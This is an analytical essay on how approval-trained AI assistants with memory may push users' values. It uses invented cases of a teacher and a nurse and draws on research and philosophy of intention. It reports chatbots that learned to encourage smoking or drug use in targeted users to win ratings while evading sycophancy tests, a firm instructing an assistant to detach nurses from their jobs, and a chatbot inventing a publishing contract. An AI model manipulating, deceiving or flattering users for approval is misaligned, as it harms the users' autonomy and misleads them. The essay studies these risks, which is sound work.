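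In one setting, a simulated user asks the chatbot whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. A user who goes ahead has a good experience and gives higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. After training, the chatbot left out the harmful consequences, and many more users went ahead. The researchers had rewarded it only for high ratings and never told it to encourage smoking.

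In another setting, users described a problem such as drug use, and the researchers made only some of them likely to reward the model for encouraging it. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged only them. It gave everyone else appropriate advice, so an average over all conversations would have looked reassuring. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often missed the manipulative models.

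Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their smoking scenario is unrealistic because it assumes that harmful choices reliably please people. The model was also small for 2024. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce harmful strategies when feedback rewards them, but not how often real feedback does so. The simulated users changed their behavior, but the experiment did not measure their values.

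### How memory feeds earlier replies into later ones

When an assistant has memory, a flattering reply can affect later conversations through the assistant's stored notes as well as through the user. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), by Mao, Zhao and colleagues, gives the example of a user who insists that throwing belongings away is never right and names a keep-everything method. The assistant records this as the user's preference. In a new conversation, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client, and the assistant tells the client to catalogue every item by that method.

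Mao and colleagues ran 1,600 such tasks on each of 16 models, using two agent programs that let a model write its own notes. Later answers still relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the model had saved it and in 35.6% where it had not. Since the models decided what to save, the gap could arise partly because they saved the more persuasive claims. But when the researchers strongly instructed one model not to save such claims, its failures fell to the level of runs without a saved note, which suggests that the notes themselves contribute to the failures.

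In 38.8% of runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning a passing opinion into a stable preference. This is how Ruth's remark about sometimes thinking of going freelance could become "values independence". Newer models fail less often. In one of the two agent programs, the failure rate was 71% for GPT-5.5 and 15% for GPT-6-Sol. But even in the newer generations, a saved note more than doubled the failure rate.

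Memory notes can also omit the correction that a user received. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user defends a mistaken view, then asked a model a related question. On moral questions with a widely accepted answer, GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's in 5.7% of cases when it had the full earlier conversation. When it had only notes from commercial memory services, it switched in 18.1% to 41.2% of cases, depending on the service. The rates stayed below 4% on science and medicine questions.

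Bensal and colleagues trace much of the increase to the step that extracts notes, which tends to keep the user's opinion and drop the assistant's objection. With one service, it made almost no difference whether the assistant had supported the user or argued back, but the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user explicitly admitted the mistake. Someone who drops an idea without telling the assistant leaves no such correction, so the old note may continue to affect its answers.

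Both of these studies used scripted users, whereas *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students to test how models answered requests for personal advice. Giving the model a memory profile of the student increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Some models also became more agreeable after synthetic conversations unrelated to the student, so part of the effect may come from a long context rather than knowledge of the person.

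*PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for long-term memory, uses the term "identity validation" for the failure closest to Ruth's case, in which a model flatters a self-image implied by its stored notes. An assistant does this if it praises Ruth for setting boundaries when she has asked about her mother's care.

### A simple model of the loop

These tests measure replies and not what happens to the user who reads them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, add the user in a mathematical model. Each person has values, and the person's assistant has a stored estimate of them. At every step, the estimate moves toward the person's values and the assistant's influence pulls the person toward the estimate:

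new value = value + α × (estimate − value)

new estimate = estimate + λ × (value − estimate)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate. The full model also includes friends, learning from experience and random exploration, but these two equations are enough to understand the loop.

Suppose the weight Ruth gives independence is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and her assistant's note overstates it as 0.6. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, after one week Ruth is at 0.36 and the estimate is at 0.57. They eventually converge at 0.5. The estimate has become accurate mainly because Ruth has moved, without any reward or plan being involved. In general, the user moves α / (α + λ) of the original gap, which is two thirds here.

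In the same equations, an outdated estimate can also hold a person back. If experience moves Ruth from 0.3 to 0.6 while the estimate is still at 0.3, she and the estimate meet at 0.4, and she loses two thirds of a change she had made for her own reasons. Tomašev and colleagues call the general risk "value lock-in". They also describe a "trust trap", in which people keep using an assistant because it agrees with them, even as both diverge from the world around them.

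The values of α and λ in this example are invented, and the model assumes that assistants pull users toward the stored estimate. In practice, friends and experience might easily outweigh that pull. The equations still show why greater accuracy doesn't always mean a better memory, since accuracy can also improve when the user changes to fit the estimate.

### Whose values should score the outcome

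If an assistant can change its users' values, training it to serve their real values over the long run doesn't by itself solve these problems, because the developer still has to decide which version of a user's values to score it by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, states the problem formally.

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a single reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. Carroll and colleagues instead give the person a changeable cognitive state, written θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function R_θ, so two versions of the same person can score the same week differently. The assistant's actions can affect both the world and θ. The developer then has at least three ways to add up a period of T weeks:

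- initial values: the sum of R_θ₀ over all weeks, where θ₀ is the person at the start
- current values: the sum of R_θₜ, where θₜ is the person in week t
- final values: the sum of R_θ_T, where θ_T is the person at the end

Consider an assistant that can either serve Ruth's present values or push her toward freelance life. Serving them earns 0.6 a week. Pushing earns only 0.4 a week for four weeks, because she finds it irritating, but afterwards she has changed and is easier to satisfy, so the assistant earns 0.9 a week. Scored by her current values, the totals over T weeks are:

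serving = 0.6T

pushing = 4 × 0.4 + 0.9 × (T − 4) = 0.9T − 2, for T of at least 4

After six weeks, serving is ahead of pushing by 3.6 to 3.4. Pushing leads from week 7, and after a year it is ahead by 44.8 to 31.2. But if the new life is worth only 0.1 a week by Ruth's original values, pushing's total for the year by those values is 1.6 + 48 × 0.1 = 6.4. For her final values, we assume that the changed Ruth looks back gratefully on the four weeks of pushing and scores them at 0.9 a week too.

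| Whose values score the year | Pushing | Serving | Cost of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 6.4 | 31.2 | Can hold people to values they have outgrown |
| Current | 44.8 | 31.2 | Rewards changing people into ones who are easier to satisfy |
| Final | 46.8 | 31.2 | Ignores any objection from the person before the change |

In this example, Ruth does not change if the assistant serves her, so all three methods give the same total. Their totals differ only if the assistant pushes her.

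Scoring by current values can reward changing the user, even though it seems the natural choice because those values belong to the person living through each week. Carroll and colleagues proved, for a simple class of cases with two sets of values and an irreversible change, that this happens whenever the change raises the long-run average score and the developer counts enough weeks. If a push lowers the score by c a week for k weeks and then raises it by g a week, it breaks even after k × (c + g) / g weeks, or 6.7 weeks for Ruth. Scoring by final values removes this delay. After five weeks, the push scores 2.5 by her current values, less than the 3.0 for serving, but 4.5 by the changed Ruth's values.

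Serving Ruth's initial values protects her from the push, but only because the assistant met her before it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who would not want to see conspiracy theories unless he became a believer. If an assistant first meets Bob as a believer and serves the values he has then, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back if he starts to doubt them. Serving initial values can even mean changing someone. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

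Scoring a system over fewer weeks reduces its incentive to push users' values, because a developer who totals only a month of a user's scores will not reward changes that raise scores only later. But short periods favour other kinds of influence. Clickbait, for example, gets an immediate click but reduces trust later, so a system scored one step at a time will choose it.

### Other ways of scoring

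Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. One scores outcomes by the values people would have developed without the system, which means giving up on helping them develop further. Another uses people's current values but forbids the system to change how those values evolve, and in most of the researchers' examples the only option this allows is to do nothing. A third relies on one set of values that someone has judged correct, which leaves open who should judge.

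Their most cautious proposal, ParetoUD, allows an assistant's behaviour only if every version of the person would score it at least as high as having no assistant. The push fails this test if Ruth, judging by her original values, would score a year without an assistant above 6.4. But much ordinary help also fails, because versions of a person often disagree.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticise ParetoUD because a rule that usually recommends inaction gives developers little guidance. They accept that assistants will influence preferences and propose limits on how. One limit, inner coherence, restricts how much conflict a system may create among a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another, reflective endorsement, requires that the person, looking back from the end, would not reject the whole course of events.

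Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as scoring by final values. The changed Ruth is content, so she would endorse the push that changed her. Kanwal and Tran also want separate limits on manipulation, and Ruth's protection would depend mostly on those limits.

How far the toy example applies to real assistants depends on the period over which developers reward them. Carroll and colleagues liken RLHF for language models to the final-values objective, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced their judgment. They also note that such training usually counts only the rating of the current reply, so it doesn't reward an assistant for accepting four weeks of poor ratings to get better ones later.

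A company could still select for the push without training a model to plan it. When OpenAI tests new versions with small groups of users, it compares usage patterns as well as ratings. Suppose one of two otherwise identical versions happened to push people like Ruth, and a company kept the one with the higher total score. A four-week test would favour the version that served her, by 2.4 to 1.6, but an eight-week test would favour the version that pushed her.

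### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude and could give them access to the conversations. Claude models read the conversations and rated each one from none to severe. In validation tests, over 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's.

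The researchers looked for three kinds of distortion:

- reality distortion: the conversation could give a user false beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion
- value-judgment distortion: the user hands moral judgments over to the assistant, for instance by asking whether they are a good person
- action distortion: the user hands over decisions or actions that express their values, such as what to write to a partner

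The ratings measure potential because a transcript rarely shows what a user truly values or does next. Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common kind, at 0.076% of conversations. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in ten thousand conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations daily.

Personal subjects carried more risk. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% in software development. Reality distortion occurred mainly through sycophantic validation, including validation of users' beliefs about their own identity. Typically, a user sought confirmation, the AI gave it, and the user built on it.

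Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found realised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, such as users who adopted a conspiracy theory and acted on it. They found realised action distortion in 0.018%, such as users who regretted sending a message the assistant had drafted. They found no realised value-judgment distortion.

Their method could easily miss it. They detected it mainly through expressions of regret or resentment within the same conversation, but a user may feel regret only years later or never mention it to the assistant. Someone whose values have changed thoroughly might also feel no regret, because they now judge by the new values. Ruth in September, for example, would tell the assistant that it had helped her.

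Ruth's conversations might not even have reached that check, which covered only conversations with moderate or severe potential. She never asked for moral verdicts, and an assistant that occasionally and subtly influences someone who still makes her own judgments counts as mild. The researchers also read each conversation separately, so they could not see a change that took nine months.

### Approval now and interests later

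To find out whether users like such conversations, Sharma and colleagues turned to a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average. So did those with signs of realised reality distortion. Where the signs pointed to realised distortion of actions or value judgments, approval was well below average. (The rated set therefore did contain some of the value-judgment cases that were missing from the main sample.)

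This contrast suggests that ratings can reveal harms that users recognise. People who already regret a message rate the conversation lower, but people who have adopted a false belief don't know that anything is wrong. Training on these ratings would discourage influence that users quickly recognise and regret, and would tend to encourage influence that they don't notice. The evidence is limited because each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

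*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider conflict between immediate satisfaction and long-term well-being. It lists a space to explore oneself without judgment and more confidence in one's abilities as short-term benefits for identity. The long-term risks include less trust in one's own judgment, unnoticed adoption of an AI's traits and unsettled professional identities. Ruth could give a thumbs-up for each benefit on the evening she felt it, while the risks might take months to appear. The paper draws these risks from existing research and does not treat training as their only cause.

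Developers can train on signals other than raw approval. Sharma and colleagues tested one alternative, a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, such as a user asking to be told what to do. For each prompt, they sampled 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the preference model to pick the best from groups of increasing size. If the preference model had favoured disempowering replies, their share would have risen as the groups grew.

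The share hardly changed, so the preference model neither reproduced nor corrected the tilt in users' ratings. The prompts were unrealistic by design, and the model that classified the replies was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect. The test also covered only single replies, so it could not have detected a preference for influence that builds up over weeks.

### Which links the evidence supports

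Approval training can push users' values in a self-reinforcing way only if several steps happen in sequence. Evidence from deployed systems mainly covers the early steps.

| Link | In deployed systems | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Users approve of agreeable replies | Shown for GPT-4o's test users and consistent with ratings of Claude | Assumed in the simulations |
| Training on approval makes replies more agreeable | OpenAI's diagnosis of one update that changed several things | Derived mathematically and reproduced with simulated users |
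| Memory makes replies more agreeable | Seen by OpenAI in some cases, with no evidence of a broad increase | Shown in tests of commercial models and memory services |
| Such replies change users' values | Not shown, though some users adopted false beliefs | Conversations shift value priorities briefly in the laboratory, but no experiment isolated agreement |
| Changed users approve more, and training reinforces the change | Not shown | Simulated users acted differently and gave higher ratings |

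The last link is the most speculative, but Ruth's change does not depend on it. If training on raters' approval had made her assistant too ready to affirm her, and its memory had kept a record of one bad evening, the two together could have pushed her toward independence even if no developer ever trained on her reaction. The last link affects whether the push would grow stronger in later versions of the assistant and reach more people like her.

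## Telling apart informing a decision and aiming to change a person

Ruth's assistant could have pushed her away from teaching even though nobody wanted her to leave. Another user might change in the same way because a company had planned it. Anyone who judges or designs such a system needs a way to tell these cases apart that doesn't depend on the outcome.

Joyce is a nurse on a respiratory ward. Nearly every night for six months she comes home and asks an assistant whether she should leave the profession. She never asks for help in becoming someone else. At the start, nursing is part of who she is, and she corrects people who call it a job. By the end, she no longer thinks of herself as a nurse, though she hasn't resigned. Suppose that this could happen with any of four assistants:

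- The informing assistant answers what she asks. It explains what happens to her registration if she stops practising, which posts have no night shifts, and why some nurses leave and others stay. She thinks it over, and her attachment fades.
- The sympathetic assistant gives the same facts in a tender tone that its developer chose for everybody. When she describes a bad shift, it dwells on how much the ward takes out of her. Nobody has noticed that, over months, this tone loosens nurses' attachment to their work.
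- The reward-trained assistant also dwells on the ward's toll. Its developer trained it on ratings collected over many months, and nurses who had stopped caring about the ward were easier to please. Training therefore strengthened the replies that had made them stop caring, much as pushing Ruth earned a higher total over a year.
- The instructed assistant runs on the website of a firm that sells retraining courses. The firm has given it a standing instruction to detach health workers from their jobs by getting them to see themselves as something else.

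### Who or what can have an aim

Aiming to change Joyce's identity means selecting or adjusting an AI system's behaviour because it makes her identify with something different. The retraining firm is the clearest case, since somebody there decided what should happen to users like her and wrote it down. Even if the firm only wants to sell courses, it planned to sell them by detaching her from nursing, and people intend the steps they take towards a goal as well as the goal. Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), a robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans and run the espresso machine.

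Training can select behaviour for its effect on users without anyone planning that effect. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, distinguish incentives from intent. A system has an incentive to behave in some way if doing so raises its reward during training. The incentive alone is weak evidence that the system behaves that way, because training may be too short, or the system too limited, to exploit it. In Joyce's case, training did produce the behaviour, though the developer may never have thought about nurses. The reward-trained assistant dwells on bad shifts because of what such replies did to earlier nurses, just as a moth has its colouring because that colouring hid its ancestors from birds.

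A model can also adjust its replies during a conversation to bring about a particular result. Carroll and colleagues describe this as intent if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They add that the term implies nothing about the system's mind or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for the system's safety.

If only human intentions counted, the developer of the reward-trained assistant could defend itself by never looking at what its training selected. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a paper on chatbots and European law, suggests several alternatives. A court could infer an AI system's intention from its designers, the product's purpose or the user, or ask whether harm was foreseeable, as in negligence. Carroll and colleagues also cite a view that pursuing a goal while being reckless about the means is enough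 for human manipulation. That view would fit a developer that wanted high ratings and didn't ask how its training was raising them.

### Would the behaviour continue if it no longer changed her?

Ward and colleagues offer a test of intention that doesn't require access to anyone's thoughts. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it also guaranteed that outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would have left the garage standing if he were getting the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. The loss of the car was a side effect, because he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed regardless.

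We can use the same reasoning to distinguish the sympathetic assistant from the reward-trained one. Suppose each developer scores a way of replying by adding how much users like it that evening to any later rise in ratings caused by changes in the users. The figures below are invented.

| Assistant and way of replying | Liked that evening | Gain from changed users | Total | Total if Joyce would change anyway |
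|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained, dwelling on the toll | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reward-trained, plain replies | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Sympathetic, dwelling on the toll | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Sympathetic, plain replies | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For the reward-trained assistant, dwelling on the toll scores 0.8 and plain replies score 0.6. If Joyce were going to stop caring about the ward whatever the assistant wrote, plain replies would score 0.9 and dwelling on the toll 0.8. Training therefore selected dwelling on the toll because it changed Joyce. For the sympathetic assistant, dwelling on the toll scores 0.7 and plain replies score 0.6 in both situations, so the change in Joyce is a side effect.

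Mixed reasons complicate the test. Suppose dwelling on the toll scored 0.7 from the evening and another 0.3 from changed users, while plain replies still scored 0.6. If the change were guaranteed either way, dwelling on the toll would still win by 1.0 to 0.9, so the simple test would find no aim, although the change added to the score. Ward and colleagues refine their definition for such cases. They look for a set of outcomes that would make the alternative just as good if all of them were guaranteed, and from which none can be left out. Here, that set contains both the pleasant evening and the changed nurse, so both count as intended. This refinement is important for judging companies, which seldom have only one reason for keeping a feature.

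Ordinary use may not reveal which outcome a system aims for. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. The agent ran to the right and appeared to be aiming for the coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its aim.

The test is harder to apply to a chatbot, because telling a model that an outcome is certain also gives it other information. GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence likely drew attention to what the text was, but a naive reading of the test would suggest that GPT-4 had wanted the user to learn. Similarly, if Joyce wrote that she had already stopped thinking of herself as a nurse, even the informing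 assistant would reply differently, because her situation would have changed. A developer could get a clearer answer by repeating the training without the later ratings and checking whether the replies still dwelt on the ward's toll.

### When she resists, does the system look for another route?

Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4 that its goal was to make the user say "banana". When a user wondered about having a banana for breakfast, the model agreed. When the user suggested an apple, it called the apple a good choice and then proposed a yellow tropical fruit that monkeys love. More generally, Carroll and colleagues say that a system's behaviour looks planned if the system adapts in a way that maintains or increases its influence on a person.

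Suppose in the fourth month Joyce writes that a patient's daughter hugged her in the corridor, and that she could never give this up. The informing assistant treats this as a reason to stay and asks whether another ward would offer more moments like it. The sympathetic assistant responds to the hug as tenderly as it did to the bad shifts, which may even draw her back towards nursing. The instructed assistant agrees that the moment was lovely, then suggests that her real gift is for people and that she could use it anywhere.

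The reward-trained assistant may have learned to find whatever works on a particular nurse, or it may only have picked up a habit of dwelling on bad shifts, whatever Joyce says. This test would not detect the habit, even though training selected it for its effect. A search for another route is therefore good evidence of an aim within the conversation, but the absence of such a search doesn't rule out that training selected the assistant's behavior for its effect.

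An assistant that aims only to inform can also persist. If Joyce wrongly believes that she would lose her registration on the day she resigned, the assistant should try a second explanation when the first one fails. It should stop once she understands, even if the facts seem to count against what she then chooses. If it keeps trying after she has understood and disagreed, it has some aim other than helping her understand.

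| Assistant | Would the behaviour continue if it no longer changed her? | Does it look for another route? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Yes | Only to correct a misunderstanding | Informing |
| Sympathetic | Yes | No | Side effect |
| Reward-trained | Training would stop favouring it, though the finished model might carry on | Only if training taught it to adapt | Aim of the training |
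| Instructed | No | Yes | Aim of the firm, which the model carries out |

### Intended and foreseen effects

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether intending a harm is morally different from merely foreseeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who allowed killing an attacker in self-defence if the defender intended only to save their own life and used no more force than necessary. The modern principle sometimes permits causing a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even when causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. In the standard example, one pilot bombs civilians to break the enemy's will, while another bombs a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. Many people would permit only the attack on the military target.

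A traditional version of the doctrine of double effect permits an act with both good and bad effects only if the act itself is good or morally neutral, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good effect is important enough to justify the bad.

The principle fits Joyce's case imperfectly, because it concerns grave harms and leaving nursing might do her good. A version by the philosopher Warren Quinn fits better. Quinn asks whether an agent deliberately involves someone in order to further the agent's own purpose through that involvement, even if the harm itself isn't useful. The retraining firm does this when it works on Joyce's sense of who she is to sell her a course. The developer of the sympathetic assistant gains nothing from her loss of attachment. Quinn allows some direct involvement, but requires a stronger justification for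 it than for a side effect.

It can be hard to separate an intended effect from a side effect. Suppose the firm rewrote its instruction so that the assistant only relieved users' guilt about leaving. On Korsgaard's account, a nurse who no longer feels at all bound by her duties on the ward has already lost much of what made her a nurse in her own eyes. The firm could hardly claim that it intended the relief and merely foresaw the loss. Philosophers don't agree on how to solve this "problem of closeness". It is less pressing here on Quinn's version of the doctrine of double effect, because the firm would still be working on Joyce's sense of duty for its own purposes.

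Judgments about intention can also be biased. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call an effect intentional when they disapprove of it. Someone who believes that hospitals cannot spare any nurses might therefore think the sympathetic assistant aimed to change Joyce, while a contented former nurse might see only kindness. The two tests offer some protection against this bias because their results don't depend on whether Joyce was right to change.

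### Objections to the distinction

Joyce ends up the same with all four assistants, so a critic may ask why anything but the outcome should matter. For some purposes, only the outcome does. A friend who wants to know whether Joyce is all right doesn't need to know how her assistant was trained. A side effect can also do more harm than a deliberate aim, for instance if a popular assistant's tone affects a million people and the retraining firm reaches a few hundred.

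But the outcomes are identical only because the example was set up that way. If Joyce's sister had changed her mind in March, or a better ward had offered her a post, the instructed assistant, unlike the sympathetic one, would have worked against the change. When an assistant has an aim, Joyce's second thoughts have less effect on the result, and they are among her best protections. The remedies also differ, because a developer can fix a harmful tone by changing it, whereas a firm that has to drop one phrase will look for another that works.

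A further objection is that all information shapes people. Joyce might have stopped thinking of herself as a nurse on the night she learned how many of her old classmates had left. But an assistant can inform a person without leaving her unchanged. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone's starting state is a poor baseline for judging harm, because people change without manipulation, and often for the better. The distinction depends on why the assistant included the fact. An assistant that aims to inform mentions the classmates who left because they bear on Joyce's question, and it mentions a post without night shifts for the same reason, even though this might keep her in nursing. Even a frank recommendation to resign need not aim to change her identity, since she could follow it and still think of herself as a nurse who no longer practises.

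Even an assistant that mentions only relevant facts must choose which of hundreds to put first. The models that Rahman and colleagues tested briefly shifted users' priorities without recommending anything. Each model also gave much the same replies to everyone, even though participants' messages varied widely, so any slant in the considerations it chose could have reached them all.

So no assistant can be guaranteed to be neutral, but that doesn't mean every assistant aims to change its users. The shift in that experiment was a side effect, since nobody had chosen the considerations for their effect on people's values. But after such a finding, developers can't call these shifts unforeseeable.

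### What developers owe for side effects they can foresee

Double effect excuses a foreseen but unintended harm only if the benefit is great enough to justify it. A doctor who gave a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stone pain might intend only to relieve the pain, but that relief could not justify the death. Michael Walzer argues that people who foresee causing harm must also try to reduce it, even if they have to accept more risk or give up some of the benefit. The benefit to the developer of the sympathetic assistant includes users' approval. A less tender tone might earn fewer good ratings from tired people at midnight, and on Walzer's view the developer should be willing to accept some of that loss.

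How much it should bear depends on the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a Catholic formulation based on how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how closely it follows, how certain it is and how strong the duty is to prevent it. By these standards, a shift in priorities that fades within minutes calls for little when nothing depends on the conversation. Joyce's case calls for more, because she returns to the same life decision every night for six months, and an assistant with memory has the information to recognise the pattern.

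The law can treat some foreseen effects as intended. Ward and colleagues define direct intent, which requires that the person wanted the outcome. They contrast it with indirect intent, which also covers the almost certain side effects of what the person directly intends. If a legal rule used that standard, a developer with firm evidence that its tone detached most nurses could be accused of indirect intent, even if it wanted only to comfort them.

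A side effect can become an aim without any change to the software. Suppose a developer discovers that its software's tone makes nurses more detached. If it keeps the tone because people find it comforting, the detachment remains a side effect, which the developer must weigh and try to reduce. If it keeps the tone because detached nurses are more likely to renew their subscriptions, it is aiming to change them. A company's records of why it kept a feature may therefore be better evidence of an aim than the feature itself.

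Removing an aim can also leave side effects untouched. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes a training objective that stops an agent from using sensitive facts about a person as a means to an end. In its toy example, a person blocks a short path, and an ordinary agent pushes them into the river to get past. An agent trained on the new objective takes the long path when the person is in the way, but can still take the short one when it is clear. A similar objective for Joyce's assistant would give no credit for ratings that rose because she had changed. This would remove the reward-trained assistant's incentive to detach her. The sympathetic assistant never had that incentive, so its behavior would not change.

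### Decisions that change the person deciding

Even an unbiased assistant could not give Joyce everything she needs, because leaving nursing may change the standards by which she would judge it. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, which they could not have known beforehand, and also changes their core preferences or goals. Becoming a parent is the standard example, and Paul also gives changing career as an example in *Choosing the self we want to be*.

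Such choices are hard to make by the usual method, which is to estimate how good and how likely each outcome is. How good a life would be depends partly on what it is like to live it, and Joyce has never lived as a former nurse. Her preferences may also change once she leaves, so she has to decide whether to judge the choice by the ones she has now or the ones she would have then.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies. Some philosophers argue that people can learn a good deal from similar experiences, as Joyce might from a long period of leave. Others think it can be enough to know how things turned out for other people. On this view, it is reasonable to look into a mystery box if everyone who has looked is glad they did, even though nobody can describe what is inside. Paul answers that someone who chooses this way relies on other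 people's valuations, when such a personal choice should rest on their own.

If 70% of former nurses say they are glad they left, Joyce has a 70% chance of being glad only if she resembles them in the ways that matter. If most of them left for better pay and she would leave because of exhaustion, the figure may not apply to her. The former nurses also judge their decision by the values they have now, as Ruth does after she changed.

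Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves, each with its own weight. For simplicity, take only two. Suppose the present Joyce would score staying at 7 and leaving at 3, while the Joyce who had left would score staying at 2 and leaving at 8. If her present self has weight w and her later self has the rest, then:

value of leaving = 3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w

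value of staying = 7w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 5w

Leaving comes out ahead if w is below 0.6. An assistant might help Joyce estimate the scores, but she can't determine what w should be from facts about nursing. An assistant that assumed a value for w without telling her would be making part of the decision for her. Paul also objects that the method treats a person's future self as somebody else.

In *Opting*, an essay from the 1980s, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already argued that ordinary decision theory does not cover such cases. She uses "opting" for a decision that transforms a person's core beliefs and desires and is impossible or prohibitively hard to reverse. The person knows this when they decide, and afterwards they keep comparing the life they chose with the one they rejected. The difficulty is that they can reason only from their present beliefs and desires, which the choice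 will replace with others they cannot foresee.

In *Big Decisions* (2006), a later version of the essay, Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring like his friends who were parents. He had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. She asks who is in a position to say whether he chose rightly, and on whose behalf.

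Ullmann-Margalit contrasts opting with two other ways of entering a new life. A convert knows that their life is about to change but sees no real alternative. A drifter makes a series of small decisions without recognising that they add up to a big one. Joyce could easily be drifting. She asks about pay scales one night and how to word an email to her manager another night, without ever deciding to stop being a nurse.

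Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI systems make this more likely. They can preserve the outward signs of choice, such as a list of options and a click to accept, while moving people towards conversion or drift. One of Ji's examples is a security guard in the Chinese province of Guangdong who wrote poetry in his spare time. Over months, a chatbot praised his poems, claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and named a place in his town where he could sign it. When nobody came, he printed more than 500 pages of the conversations and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

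False information caused much of the harm in that case, but Ji's argument also covers accurate predictions. A system may correctly estimate Joyce's chances of finding other work and, by presenting a figure, make her future seem more settled than it is. Ji doesn't measure how often this happens. The paper also describes conversion as coerced, whereas Ullmann-Margalit's convert need only feel that there is no other way. Ji's main point doesn't depend on conversion being coerced, or on anyone aiming to change a person. The sympathetic assistant could produce an illusion of opting just as the instructed one could.

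### What informing can and cannot supply

Ji proposes a standard called "existential honesty", which requires a system to acknowledge what it cannot predict, what values its advice presupposes and which alternatives it makes less visible. Under this standard, a system would tell Joyce that she may come to judge the decision by different standards, and that the contentment of former nurses is evidence about people who may have been changed by leaving. It would also admit that she cannot learn from any survey how much weight to give the person she is now.

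Information can still change what kind of decision Joyce faces. Ullmann-Margalit suggests breaking a big decision into smaller steps that a person can reverse, as a couple might live together before they marry. Joyce could take unpaid leave, try a post in a clinic or find out how long she can keep her registration without practising. But people also drift into big decisions through a series of small steps. The difference is whether she knows the steps are part of a big decision, so an assistant that suggests them should tell her that they are and agree with her on a date to review them.

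The case for only informing people is especially strong in decisions like these. *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy* (Akhlaghi, 2022) argues that people have a moral right to discover who they will become through their own transformative choices. Others therefore have a duty not to interfere, though stronger considerations can outweigh it. According to Christ's College, Cambridge, Akhlaghi grants that some advice a person has asked for, such as factual information, can be permissible. Akhlaghi asks when people may try to prevent such a choice, whereas the retraining firm pushes Joyce into one. *Don't Tell Me to Change* (Silver, 2026) defends a right not to undergo a transformative experience, which covers her case more directly.

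Both rights are open to dispute, and Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald question Akhlaghi's in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*. Neither right would prevent an assistant from telling Joyce that she has asked the same question on more than a hundred nights and that for the past few weeks she has written about nurses as "they", which she may not have noticed.

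## Testing whether a change of values is the user's own

The tests in Joyce's case sorted the four assistants but did not show whether her new values were her own. An assistant with no aim might leave her indifferent to patients, which she would hate to discover, while the retraining firm might push her into a life she was already growing towards. Philosophers have proposed several ways to judge whether a changed value is a person's own. Three invented cases show where the proposals differ.

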